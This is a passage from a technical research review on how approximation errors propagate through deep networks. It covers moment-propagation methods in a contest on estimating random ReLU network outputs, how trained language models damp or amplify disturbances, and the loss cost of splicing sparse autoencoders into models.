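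This can happen because, under the Gaussian formula, a ReLU's average output rises with both the mean and the standard deviation of its input. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the true standard deviation is 1, so the average output is 0.3989. A chain that estimates them as 0.008 and 0.99 gets 0.3990, because the error in the mean raises the output and the error in the standard deviation lowers it by almost the same amount. Correcting only the standard deviation changes the estimate to 0.4030 and increases the error from 0.00002 to 0.004.

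Correcting only the mean would do just as much harm in this example, but it helped greatly in the contest networks, because covariance errors have little effect within any one deep layer. With the means reset at every layer, the final squared error was 1.64 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.16 × 10⁻⁶ when all the inputs to the last step were exact. The covariance error from all the earlier layers therefore added only about 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ in that step. Near the end of a 32-layer network, most neurons are nearly always on or nearly always off, so the standard deviation hardly matters. Covariance errors affect the result gradually, as each layer converts a little of them into errors in the mean, which later layers carry forward.

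Other entrants ran similar tests. Hyojun Kwon's report, *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), describes a chain that also tracks each neuron's third cumulant. Substituting exact variances alone made its final squared error ten times as large. Exact covariances reduced the error in the first 14 layers but increased it in later ones, for a net increase of 4.7%. When Kwon added a learned correction that kept the means fairly accurate, exact covariances helped at every layer and cut the final squared error by 32%. This is what we would expect if the errors had been offsetting each other, because once most of the error in the mean is gone, the covariance error has little left to offset.

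### Better steps, worse chains

A more accurate step can also make the whole chain less accurate. Henry added the third- and fourth-cumulant corrections described in the previous section, using true cumulants. On exact inputs, they cut the squared error of the mean from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, a factor of 180. But in the full chain, similar corrections to the means and covariances raised the final squared error from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵.

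Several entrants' corrections failed for a simpler reason: according to Henry's census, they had used the wrong sign for the third-cumulant term. With the right sign and true cumulants, the correction made a single final step about ten times more accurate, but it still made results worse inside the chain. A sign error can't explain Henry's own result, since the wrong sign would not have given a 180-fold improvement on exact inputs.

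Kwon tried using a skewed bell curve as the local approximation instead of the usual expansion. The curve was about 28% more accurate when its inputs were exact, but it raised the final squared error by 1.4%. Its advantage had disappeared by about the fifth layer, because the error it removed was roughly a hundredth of the error already in the mean.

A learned step failed much more badly. Kwon trained a model to correct each layer's output, and it cut the one-step error of the mean by 40% on networks it had not seen. But when the model ran on its own output for 32 layers, the final squared error was 1.1 × 10⁻², about 120 times that of the uncorrected chain.

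### Corrections fitted to the chain's own errors

Henry got better results by fitting the corrections to the states the chain actually reaches. He fitted layer 1 first, ran the chain with that correction in place, fitted layer 2 to the result, and continued to layer 32. Each layer has 16 coefficients, which he fitted on 40 networks and then froze. The corrections also use cumulants estimated by running 4,096 random inputs through the network.

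He compares this to DAgger, a 2011 method for training a program to imitate an expert. A program that has seen only an expert's driving doesn't learn what to do after drifting out of its lane, because the expert rarely drifts. DAgger lets the program drive, records what the expert would have done in the situations it gets into, and adds those examples to the training data. Henry's corrections likewise learn from inputs that contain earlier errors. Sparse autoencoders for splicing can also be trained on inputs with or without earlier errors.

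On ten validation networks, with new random inputs, the squared error fell about 8.4-fold, to 7.45 × 10⁻⁶. Henry had used those ten networks repeatedly while designing the method, so he also tested the frozen coefficients on 56 others. The error on those fell 9.3-fold, from 7.55 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.13 × 10⁻⁶, so the gain did not come from tuning to the validation set.

The gain is better evidence about the chain than about efficient estimation, because the corrected chain was only slightly more accurate than an average of the 4,096 sampled outputs it used. Individual outputs vary across inputs by about 0.04 in mean square, so that average would have a squared error of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

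Roughly half of its remaining error came from noise in the sampled cumulants. Henry tried a filter that reduced this noise by scaling the cumulant estimates down. The filter lowered the variance of the final estimates by 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, but it added 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ of squared bias, about 16 times the reduction in variance. The total error nearly doubled. Refitting all the coefficients with the filter in place still left the error 22% higher than without it.

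Henry attributes the 16-to-1 ratio to a chain that cancels noise and amplifies consistent bias. Ordinary addition could produce much of this asymmetry, because errors that share a direction add up faster than independent ones. The ratio comes from one filter on ten networks, all of which Henry had used for fitting, so other filters could give quite different values.

Another test gives more direct evidence of cancellation. The 4,096 runs supply both the third cumulants of single neurons and the joint cumulants of pairs. These two sets of cumulants affect the chain in opposite directions, so their noise partly cancels. Making only the single-neuron cumulants more accurate raised the final squared error by 13%, while making both sets more accurate lowered it by 42%.

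### Why errors in the mean persist

Kwon attributes the failure of covariance propagation to its gain. In a critical network, a small error in the means has a gain of about 1 at each layer, so it stays about the same size through later layers, and every layer adds more error.

Deep in the network, the gain is about 1 for the same reason as with a disturbance to a single input. The weights double the mean square of the error, and it halves again because half of the neurons are off. In the first layer, every neuron is on for half of the inputs and passes on half of any error in its mean, so the gain is only about 0.7. A gain of 1 therefore describes the later layers better than the first.

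Errors from early layers reach the output. Kwon replaced the estimated means with true ones in the first few layers and estimated the remaining layers as before. Correcting the first 8 layers removed 56% of the error that exact means could remove, and correcting the first 12 removed 71%. Early layers also have larger local errors, because more of their neurons switch on and off depending on the input.

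An error in scale that is shared across a layer is especially persistent. If a layer's estimated means and standard deviations are all 1% too high, its estimated average outputs are also 1% too high, whatever the weights. Small overestimates of this kind keep their relative size through every later layer, which may be how the 0.8% excess builds up.

### The third order at 32 layers

Tracking third-order cumulants shrinks the local error, so it should help most where local errors accumulate. Kwon ran ARC's algorithm on three width-256 networks at each of four depths. The table shows how many times smaller the squared error was with K = 3 than with K = 2, and how much the K = 3 error grew each time the depth doubled.

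| Layers | Advantage of K = 3 | Growth in raw error | Growth in normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | – | – |
| 8 | 55 | 3.1 | about 6 |
| 16 | 8 | 7.9 | about 19 |
| 32 | 1.3 | 11.8 | about 33 |

The (L/n)ᴷ conjecture, read as an equality, predicts growth by a factor of 8 each time the depth doubles. The raw growth figures average close to 8, but the conjecture is about error divided by output variance, and the output variance falls with depth. The last column adjusts for this using the wide-network formula from the previous section, and the adjusted growth is well above 8 at the larger depths. The growth figures for 8 layers are probably too low, because noise in the reference values made up a good part of the measured error at 4 layers.

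Kwon concludes that the conjecture's constant grows with depth, which would make the conjecture false. Three networks per depth are too few to establish that, and K = 3 did worse than K = 2 on one of the three 32-layer networks. Larger tests found a bigger advantage for higher orders. pscamillo's multiplication by 0.992 cut the error about threefold, but this only matched full third-order propagation. Henry's August update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026) describes a test on 30 networks by an entrant called Team Puffi, in which the K = 3 error grew as depth to the power 2.69, or about 6.5-fold per doubling of depth. At 32 layers, fourth-order propagation had less than half the error of third-order propagation.

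Those results are evidence that the series doesn't simply break down at 32 layers. They don't show that the conjecture holds in its exact form, because Team Puffi's raw error would also grow faster if divided by the output variance. The fourth order also needs a lot of memory, and Kwon's run at 32 layers ran out on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

### How far the cancellation goes

Kwon's and Henry's accounts are compatible. Errors in the mean last to the end of the network because the gain is near 1, and correcting the covariances alone makes the result worse because their errors offset those in the means.

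The reset experiments show that covariance errors offset errors in the mean. Henry also describes the errors of different layers as anticorrelated, but the experiments don't show that the mean errors from different layers offset one another. The common 0.8% overestimate suggests that some of these mean errors reinforce each other.

The cancellation is also modest. Restoring the true covariances raised the typical error from about 0.0077 to 0.0100, so the covariance errors had been cancelling a little under a quarter of the output error that would otherwise have occurred. Accuracy at each layer is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole chain, but cancellation doesn't make the chain reliable.

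Two other entrants reached similar conclusions. In one test described in Henry's update, trim_qewas could predict most of the error that each step makes in the standard deviations (R² of 0.84), but got the best results by not using the prediction. keenanpepper trained a whole 32-layer chain end to end and found that putting true values into it made its estimates worse. The second result is less surprising, because end-to-end training favors layers that compensate for one another.

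No theorem yet predicts how much of the error will cancel. Henry's census lists the behaviour of the covariance errors as an open problem. Henry expects similar cancellation in trained networks, because his argument doesn't depend on random weights, but he hasn't measured it. His corrections would be harder to transfer, since fitting them requires many networks with similar statistics.

### Using an inaccurate chain to improve sampling

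Kwon used the analytic chain only up to layer 6, where it is still fairly accurate, to reduce sampling noise. When 6,000 random inputs run through a network, their average activations at layer 6 differ slightly from the true averages by chance. The chain gives a good estimate of this difference. A regression on the same runs then predicts how the difference affects the output, and subtracting the predicted effect removes part of the noise. Statisticians call the layer-6 activations a control variate.

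Middle layers work best for this, reducing the variance 2.39-fold on runs that Kwon had not used to fit the regression. At layer 1, the chain's error is negligible, but the activations predict little of the final output, and using them reduces the variance only about 1.2-fold. Activations just before the output could reduce it about 110-fold if their true averages were known, but the chain's error there is so large that the result is worse than plain sampling.

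The best depth for the control layer therefore depends on how quickly the chain's error grows. Kwon calculated that removing 20% of the remaining error in the mean at layer 12 would make that layer a better choice than the middle layers. In a related test by an entrant called mliston, a control at layer 24 removed 45% of the squared error when the averages were nearly exact. Deeper controls did even better with those averages, but did worse with averages from an ordinary chain.

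### Why sampling won

The Phase 1 budget allowed about 65,000 runs of the network. These are results on the public networks, scored as in Phase 2, so lower is better:

| Method | Raw squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Team Puffi's cumulant method | 2.66 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Henry's corrected chain | 5.89 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
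| Kwon's sampling with a control variate | 2.57 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.90 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi's sampling with a control variate | 1.89 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Public leader, method unpublished | 3.63 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.85 × 10⁻⁸ |

Team Puffi's sampler replaced random inputs with 66,048 inputs whose directions cover the sphere very evenly. Several other teams built the same set, and one of them, kaileh57, proved that in the infinite-width limit no fixed set of that size with non-negative weights can have a discrepancy more than 0.024% lower than this one's. The public leader did about five times better than such sets usually do, and nobody outside the team knows how. Two entries ranked above it, with errors too small to have come from any published method, but they disappeared when AIcrowd recomputed the leaderboard in August.

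Covariance propagation looks better when sampling is limited to the same compute. Henry compared the two at five widths and seven depths, and at width 256 and depth 32 their median errors were almost equal. Sampling matched covariance propagation's accuracy at a depth of about 24 layers for width 128, 32 for width 256 and at least 48 for width 1,024. These depths fit the conjecture for K = 2. Covariance propagation takes about as much compute as 2n samples, so sampling's normalised error is 1/(2n). Setting this equal to the conjectured error, a multiple of (L/n)², gives a depth proportional to √n, so doubling the width increases the depth at which the methods are equally accurate by about 41%.

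The public scores may understate every method's error. A contestant raised the risk of overfitting in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (marius_binner, 2026), and the reply was that every entry ran on 50 public and 50 private networks. keenanpepper found the public 50 unusually easy. Only 0.19% of 20,000 random resamples from the full set of networks had an average error as low. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on private networks when it opened Phase 2, so the official held-out ranking was not yet available.

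In entrants' own tests on held-out networks, Henry's corrections kept their advantage, but gains from adapting the method to each network usually did not last. For example, Kwon chose the control layer for each network using a rule tuned on ten networks. The rule lowered the error by 4% on those ten but raised it by about 10% on 20 new ones.

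## Whether networks amplify or damp small disturbances

The contest networks had a gain of about 1 because of the size of their random weights. With other weights, or another activation function, a random network can amplify small disturbances or damp them, and theory predicts which. No comparable theory covers trained language models, but experiments suggest that their response depends on the size and direction of the disturbance as well as on the network.

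### Order and chaos in random networks

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated what happens to two nearby inputs in a very wide random network. Let the weights have variance σ_w²/n, and let each neuron also add a random constant, its bias. Within a few layers, the mean square of the neurons' inputs usually settles at a fixed value q. From then on, each layer multiplies the squared size of a small random disturbance by

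$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\;\mathbb E\big[\phi'(\sqrt q\,z)^2\big],$$

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function and z is a standard Gaussian. The weights multiply the disturbance's mean square by σ_w², and each neuron then multiplies its share by its own squared slope. Because χ measures squared size, the gain is √χ.

If χ is below 1, the two inputs become more alike at every layer. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, describe the rate with a depth scale,

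$$\xi=-\frac{1}{\ln\chi},$$

which is the number of layers that shrink the squared difference by a factor of about 2.7. If χ is 0.9, the depth scale is 9.5 layers, and 32 layers shrink a small disturbance to about 19% of its original size.

If χ is above 1, small differences grow exponentially at first and then level off. They must level off because the activations have a fixed typical length, and two unrelated vectors of that length are only about 1.4 times that length apart. In an approximate analysis, an error that reached this limit would leave a vector unrelated to the correct one.

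At χ = 1 the depth scale is infinite, and differences change more slowly than exponentially. The contest's ReLU networks are in this class, because ReLU's average squared slope is 1/2 and their weights have variance 2/n. The earlier formula for the cosine similarity c between two inputs shows what slow change means here. When c is close to 1, one layer changes 1 − c to about

$$(1-c)\,\big(1-0.30\sqrt{1-c}\,\big).$$

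Two vectors that differ by 14% of their length have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and one layer reduces their squared difference by 3%. If they differ by only 1.4%, one layer reduces the squared difference by 0.3%.

Choosing a different weight variance for a ReLU network without biases doesn't change this, because the activations then grow or shrink at the same rate as the disturbance, and its relative size stays the same. Changing the activation function does. For networks whose weights keep the activations at a constant size, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) prove in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that depth makes the outputs for different inputs nearly independent if the activation function averages zero over a standard Gaussian, and leaves them correlated if it doesn't. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU gives it an average of zero. The weights then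 need a variance of 2.93/n to keep the activations at a constant size, which raises χ to 1.47. Over 32 layers, a disturbance that stayed small enough for the formula to apply would grow about 460-fold, while in the ordinary ReLU network it would not grow.

Networks that can be trained tend to start near χ = 1. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths and found that training worked only when the depth was not much larger than the depth scale. They also studied dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. If two copies of the same input pass through a network with different neurons switched off, the copies never become identical, however few neurons are switched off. Approximating every layer should have a similar effect, because each layer adds a new error even if old ones may fade.

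### What residual connections change

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, showed that residual connections can replace exponential growth with something slower.

Their clearest case uses tanh, an activation function that flattens out at −1 and 1. Every layer adds a bounded amount, so the mean square of the stream grows in proportion to depth. The inputs to tanh grow as well, which puts more neurons on the flat parts of the curve, where a disturbance has little effect. Layer l therefore multiplies the squared size of a small disturbance by about 1 + a/√l, where a depends on the weights. Over L layers, the product is roughly

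$$e^{\,2a\sqrt L}.$$

Doubling the exponent takes four times as many layers, compared with twice as many in a plain chaotic network. The squared distance between two ordinary inputs, which don't start close together, grows only in proportion to depth.

ReLU is an exception, because it never flattens out for positive inputs. In one of Yang and Schoenholz's simulations, each layer multiplied the squared size of the stream by about 2.27, and the numbers became too large for the computer after around 100 layers. But a small disturbance grows at the same rate, so it stays the same fraction of the stream.

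Designers can also limit the growth by shrinking each layer's output in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. The squared size of a disturbance then grows by a factor of about 1 + s²/L per layer, where s is a constant, and by a factor of at most e^(s²) across all layers. With s = 1, the disturbance itself grows by at most 65%, whatever the depth. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives a limit of this kind for the relative change in a network's output.

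### Following one disturbance to the last layer

The norm of a trained transformer's residual stream also tends to grow with depth, so a disturbance can grow in absolute terms while shrinking relative to the stream. For example, a disturbance that starts at 1% of the stream's norm and doubles while the stream grows tenfold ends up at 0.2%.

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer language model, and compared the stream with the undisturbed one at every later layer. When the noise was 1% as large as the stream, the relative size of the disturbance usually grew if the noise entered at an early layer. If it entered at a middle or late layer, the disturbance shrank steadily and the stream turned back towards its original direction. Layers only a few positions apart sometimes differed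 considerably, but the overall pattern was the same in other model families.

When the noise was only 0.01% as large as the stream, it grew wherever it entered. The stream lengthens equally in both experiments, so its growth can't fully explain why the larger noise shrank. Jing and colleagues conclude that large disturbances engage the nonlinear parts of the layers, which push the stream back towards its usual values, while small disturbances follow the Jacobians and accumulate.

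Rounding may explain part of the growth at 0.01%. The experiments used 16-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers are about 0.05% to 0.1% apart, so two runs that differ at all can round differently at every later layer. Jing and colleagues argue that the smooth transition between small and large noise rules out numerical artifacts, but the transition would also be smooth if rounding error gradually mattered less as the noise grew.

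Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, observed a rounding floor of this kind. They disturbed the embedding of a single token (a word or part of a word) in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, gave qualitatively the same results. In the middle layers, the response was proportional to the size of the disturbance, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, until the disturbance became so small that rounding dominated. The linear recursion therefore works well for small disturbances above the rounding floor.

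*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports larger absolute growth. It compares disturbances that turn an activation vector with ones that change its length. Both started with a size of 5.0. By the last layer, the turning disturbance had grown 24.8-fold and the length disturbance 7.8-fold. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the turning disturbance raised the loss 24.4 times as much as the length disturbance did. These growth figures don't show whether the disturbances grew relative to the residual stream.

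*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports recovery from a different kind of change, a steering vector, which researchers add to the stream to alter a model's behaviour. Over later layers, the cosine similarity between the steered and unsteered streams rose back towards 1, and the component along the steering vector decayed exponentially. The rising similarity is better evidence of damping than the decay because it reflects all directions. The decay alone would be weak evidence, since layers can convert a disturbance in one direction into a disturbance in another.

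### What normalisation does

The attention block and the perceptron in each layer usually receive a rescaled copy of the stream, with a standard length. For a common version of this step, called RMSNorm, Jaca and colleagues give the Jacobian

$$J=\frac{1}{S}\left(I-\frac{x\,x^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right),\qquad S=\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt n}.$$

Normalization removes the part of a disturbance that points along the stream x, which helps explain why changes in length did less damage than changes in direction. It then divides the rest by S, the typical size of the stream's entries, so if the stream has doubled in length, a disturbance of fixed size enters the next block half as large.

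The residual connection, however, carries the original disturbance past the normalisation step, including the part that normalisation removes. Normalisation therefore limits how strongly a layer reacts to an earlier error but doesn't erase the error from the residual stream. Attention and perceptrons can amplify what remains. Jaca and colleagues found that the perceptrons, measured on their own, amplified an average disturbance in all but the first few layers. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the overall effect as a product of damping and amplifying factors, none of which is certain to be below 1, and treats whether the product grows as an empirical question.

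### Stable regions around real activations

Damping is easiest to see when a researcher moves a model gradually from one input to another. In *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token. They replaced the activation at that token with a series of blends of the two prompts' activations and ran the rest of the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. For some pairs, the output barely changed at first, then switched abruptly to resemble the second prompt's output, and then barely changed again. For other pairs, the output changed fairly evenly throughout.

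A toy example shows how layers can produce such a switch by damping disturbances inside a region and amplifying those at the boundary. The first activation is at 0, the second is at 1, and each layer moves a position x to 3x² − 2x³. A blend at 0.2 moves to 0.104, then 0.030, then 0.003. A blend at 0.45 ends up near 0 after seven layers, while one at 0.55 ends up near 1.

In GPT-2 Large, the switch became sharper with every layer between the blend and the measurement. The perceptrons caused this: when Shinkle and Heimersheim held the perceptrons' outputs fixed, the flat stretches disappeared, whereas holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect. Normalisation isn't necessary for the flat stretches, which were almost unchanged in a version of the model without it.

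Earlier work found that training creates these stable regions. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studied them in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that randomly initialised models have no such regions, and that the boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models. The random networks in the contest therefore lacked a source of damping that trained language models have.

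In a flat stretch, the response is small compared with the difference between two real inputs but not necessarily zero, which is compatible with the proportional response that Jaca and colleagues measured. The experiments may cover three ranges of disturbance size. Very small disturbances propagate according to the Jacobians, somewhat larger ones are damped, and those large enough to cross a boundary grow and produce a different output. Nobody appears to have measured all three ranges in the same model with the same method.

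### Repair after a component is removed

Removing part of a model is a much larger disturbance, and later parts often make up for some of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises the older evidence. In a circuit that completes sentences with the correct name, a backup attention head became active when researchers removed the main ones, and heads that had suppressed the name had less effect. Researchers also saw whole layers compensating for one another in Chinchilla 7B, and named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later attributed self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a small number of neurons.

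Normalisation can contribute even if no component changes what it does. Suppose the stream has two parts at right angles, with lengths 4 and 3, so its total length is 5. Rescaling the stream to length 1 gives the larger part a length of 0.8. If the smaller part disappears, the larger part is rescaled to length 1 instead, so later layers receive it 25% more strongly.

Repair also has limits. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia-410M. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more. Heads that normally suppress the copying of earlier words also suppressed it less, which offset some of the loss. By the tenth removal, however, almost no suppression remained, so weakening it further could offset little more. In the paper's tests on other models, too, repair did not match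 the contribution that had been removed. A network that recovers from one damaged component may therefore not recover when every layer is slightly wrong.

Layers also counteract one another in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* compares the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, their average cosine similarity was about −0.2. If the two vectors have equal length, the later layer cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one added. In OLMo 7B, the pattern emerged between 5% and 21% of the way through training. It never appeared in GPT-2 or the Phi models.

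In that paper's experiments, changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. If an approximation overstates a layer's output, the next layer might therefore remove part of the excess. But the next layer cancelled the contribution almost completely in some directions and reinforced it in others.

The same paper cites a 2024 study by Lad and colleagues in which models tolerated having layers swapped. Residual connections explain some of this tolerance even without repair. If two neighbouring layers add f(x) and g(x) to the stream, swapping them changes the result by about

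$$J_g\,f(x)-J_f\,g(x),$$

where J_f and J_g are the Jacobians of the two additions. Both layers still add nearly the same vectors, so the result changes only to the extent that each layer reacts to the other. Skipping a layer is a harsher test, because its own contribution disappears as well.

### Why crowded layers may need to remove noise

There is also a theoretical reason to expect damping. Many interpretability researchers think language models use superposition, meaning they represent more features than the stream has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature causes small false readings of the others. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, point out that in toy models this interference seems to grow out of control unless the network corrects it. Hänni and co-authors made the theoretical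 case for this in the same year.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the noise could grow. Suppose that a stream with 4,096 dimensions represents 100,000 features as random directions, and that 50 of them are active with a value of 1. Two random directions overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. An inactive feature should read 0, but its overlaps with the 50 active features have random signs and add up to a typical false reading of √50/64, or 0.11. If the next layer reads every feature and writes each result along a new random direction, all 100,000 readings add interference, and the typical false reading rises to about 0.57. One more layer raises it to 2.9, almost three times the value of an active feature.

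A threshold prevents this. If each layer discards readings below 0.5, only about three in a million of the original false readings remain. That is about 0.3 features out of 100,000, so the next layer inherits almost no noise.

The same threshold would remove an analysis error spread thinly over many features, but not one that gave a single inactive feature a value of 1, because that feature would look the same as a truly active one. The example also assumes that features are either on or off. If their strength carries information, a threshold can't restore the correct strength.

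Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a prediction of this theory: models should react more to a change along one feature than to the same amount of change spread over several. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards chosen directions, and recorded how far they had to go before the stream near the end of the model changed by a set amount. For a mixture of two directions, let u and v be the push along each, as a fraction of the push it would need alone. The measurements fit

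$$u^p+v^p=1.$$

If p is 2, an even mixture needs the same total push as either direction alone, and a higher p means it needs more. Directions for concepts such as gender or wealth had a median p of 2.30, and directions from an SAE had a median of 2.19. Random directions gave 2.02. Five other models gave similar results for the concept directions.

The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a single feature does. The true effect may be stronger, because the tested directions probably match the model's features imperfectly. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for approximate ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also allow that the flat stretches could come from general robustness, or from a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface of normal values, rather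 than from the correction of individual features.

### Random noise and the errors of an analysis

Most of these experiments used random noise, but the errors of an approximate analysis aren't random. A random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions has very little of its length along any one direction. Suppose 10 of 4,096 directions have a gain of 10 and the rest have a gain of 0.5. Random noise would shrink to about 70% of its original size, while an error along one of the ten would grow tenfold.

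Real models react much more strongly to disturbances in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found up to a 70-fold difference in how much the model's predictions changed between the most and least sensitive directions they tested. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding that SAE errors change predictions more than random errors of the same size, so SAE errors seem to include sensitive directions.

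Gaussian approximations may run into a related problem. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, drew artificial activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the replacement that assumed density filtering makes. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, real activations usually got longer from layer to layer, while artificial ones got shorter at many layers. At the layer that best separated the two in each model, a real activation grew more than an artificial one in at least 96% of comparisons.

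As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth came to resemble that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, but an activation can become more like a real one without returning to the correct one. The models also stretched the space between two real activations, which keeps them apart, but not between two artificial ones. A layer could therefore move an approximate activation into a different input's region, and later layers would then preserve the mistake.

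Pruning provides some evidence that tests with random noise can predict the effects of structured errors. Pruning sets many of a model's weights to zero, and the resulting errors depend on the weights and the input. Jing and colleagues used their noise measurements to decide how much to prune each layer, removing more weights from layers whose noise later layers had damped. With 70% of the weights removed, this improved perplexity (the exponential of the loss) in 25 of 28 comparisons across seven models. In one comparison, perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B fell from 30.55 to 23.19, while random adjustments of the same kind raised it to 36.72. The unpruned model scored 5.12, so most of the harm from pruning remained despite the damping.

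The noise-based rule compares less favourably with other pruning rules. One of these prunes early layers least, on the assumption that errors accumulate. When both rules used the same basic pruning method, it did better than the noise-based version of that 30.55 baseline on five of the seven models. Jing and colleagues also found that errors from early layers tend to grow, so the two rules are partly consistent. Their results support using random noise to compare layers, but not to predict how much of a structured error will survive.

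SAE errors are also much larger than the disturbances in these tests. Jing and colleagues observed damping with noise at 1% of the stream's length, whereas the SAE errors in the Gemma model described earlier were between 24% and 73% as large as the activations' typical variation. Errors that large could carry an activation across the boundary of a stable region, where later layers amplify the difference.

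## Sparse autoencoders spliced into one layer and into all

Splicing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a language model directly shows how errors of that size affect the model. A single splice usually makes the model's predictions moderately worse. Researchers who spliced several layers at once have found different results. The total damage was sometimes less than the sum of the damage from each splice alone, sometimes slightly more, and sometimes probably far more. When Anthropic replaced every perceptron in an 18-layer model, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

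### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two halves of an SAE as

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

In the encoder, on the left, the function σ sets most of the coefficients in z to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest coefficients, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps every coefficient above a threshold learned separately for each direction. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the SAE's directions, and both b's are constants. The SAE is trained to make the squared length of the error small while keeping few directions active.

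That limit on active directions itself causes error. Suppose an activation is the sum of four directions at right angles, with coefficients 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the SAE can use only two, so it keeps the ones with coefficients 5 and 3. The squared length of the activation is 36 and that of the discarded part is 2, so the SAE accounts for 94% of the squared length, but the error's length is still 24% of the activation's.

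### Two scores for a splice

The more direct score is the rise in cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. A rise of 0.1 nats means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 10%, and a rise of 1 nat means it falls by 63%.

The other common score is the share of loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula

$$\text{recovered}=\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\text{CE}_{\text{splice}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\text{CE}_{\text{clean}}},$$

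where CE is the loss of the untouched model (clean), the spliced model (splice) or a model whose activation at that layer is all zeros (zero). A perfect splice scores 100%, and one that does no better than zeros scores 0%.

This score can make an SAE look better than it is, because replacing the residual stream with zeros removes nearly everything that the earlier layers computed, so the denominator can be huge. Suppose zeroing the stream raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.73 to 11.8, the loss from guessing uniformly among the model's 128,000 tokens. A splice that added 0.09 nats would then recover 99% of the loss, and one that added a full nat would still recover 89%.

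Training compute gives a more demanding comparison. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-layer model to a loss of 2.71. It had reached 2.84 after 27% of its training and 2.94 after 12%, so an approximation that raises the final loss by 0.23 nats makes it no better than it was after 12% of training. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) describes a similarly poor result for GPT-4, a much larger model. When Gao and co-authors spliced an SAE with 16 million directions into one of its layers, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

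### The cost of one splice

Delisle and Tan (2026) report the most consistent recent figures in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a TopK SAE on the middle layer of each of nine models. Each SAE had four times as many directions as the stream has dimensions, with 64 of them active.

| Model | Loss before | Rise after splice | Variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the main direction |
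|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.54 | 0.176 | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 0.159 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.108 | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 1.3% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.11 | 0.089 | 4.7% | 20.8% |
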